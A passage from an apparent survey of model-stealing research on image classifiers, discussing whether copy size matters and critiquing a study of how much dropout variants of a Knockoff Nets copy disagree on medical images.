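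The idea that the largest network makes the best copy has held up less well. Among modern networks, size usually made a difference of a point or two, and smaller ones sometimes won when there were few queries. Pal and colleagues had found that copies trained from scratch did best when they matched the victim's size, and that larger ones could lose 12 points. Liang and colleagues saw no such penalty for larger ResNets, but a larger vision transformer did worse than a ResNet even with pretraining. They attribute this to the limited data and warn that overly complex networks can be counterproductive. Their test doesn't directly check the ActiveThief result, because they used relevant images and didn't know how large the victims were. Nobody has yet repeated the ActiveThief comparison using unrelated images and both pretrained and from-scratch copies.

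### Copies that score alike but answer differently

High average agreement can hide differences on individual pictures. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji tried to measure how much the victim's answers determine the copy. Three of their seven datasets contain medical images (chest X-rays, retinal scans and breast ultrasound), and the others contain census records and financial text. In the image experiments, the victim and the copy were both pretrained ResNet-50s, and the queries came from the victim's own dataset.

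After making a copy with Knockoff Nets, they produced 5,000 variants of it using dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's units. They repeated this for shares from 1% to 10%. They then calculated discrepancy, the largest share of test images on which any single variant disagrees with the copy, and ambiguity, the share of test images on which at least one variant disagrees with it.

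On chest X-rays, agreement with the victim stayed near 96% and discrepancy below 4.4%, but ambiguity rose from 30% to 72% as the researchers switched off more units. They conclude that high agreement doesn't make a copy interchangeable with the victim, since many patients could get a different result from an equally faithful copy.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the ambiguity figures make the problem look larger than it is because ambiguity grows with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants changed the label of a random 0.1% of images, about 99% of images would change at least once, even though any one variant would be almost identical to the copy. For someone who uses a single copy, the discrepancy of less than 4.4% is more informative. The variants are also disturbed versions of one copy, and copies trained separately by different attackers might differ more. The researchers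 didn't apply dropout to the victim, so the results don't show whether the copy's labels are less stable than the victim's.
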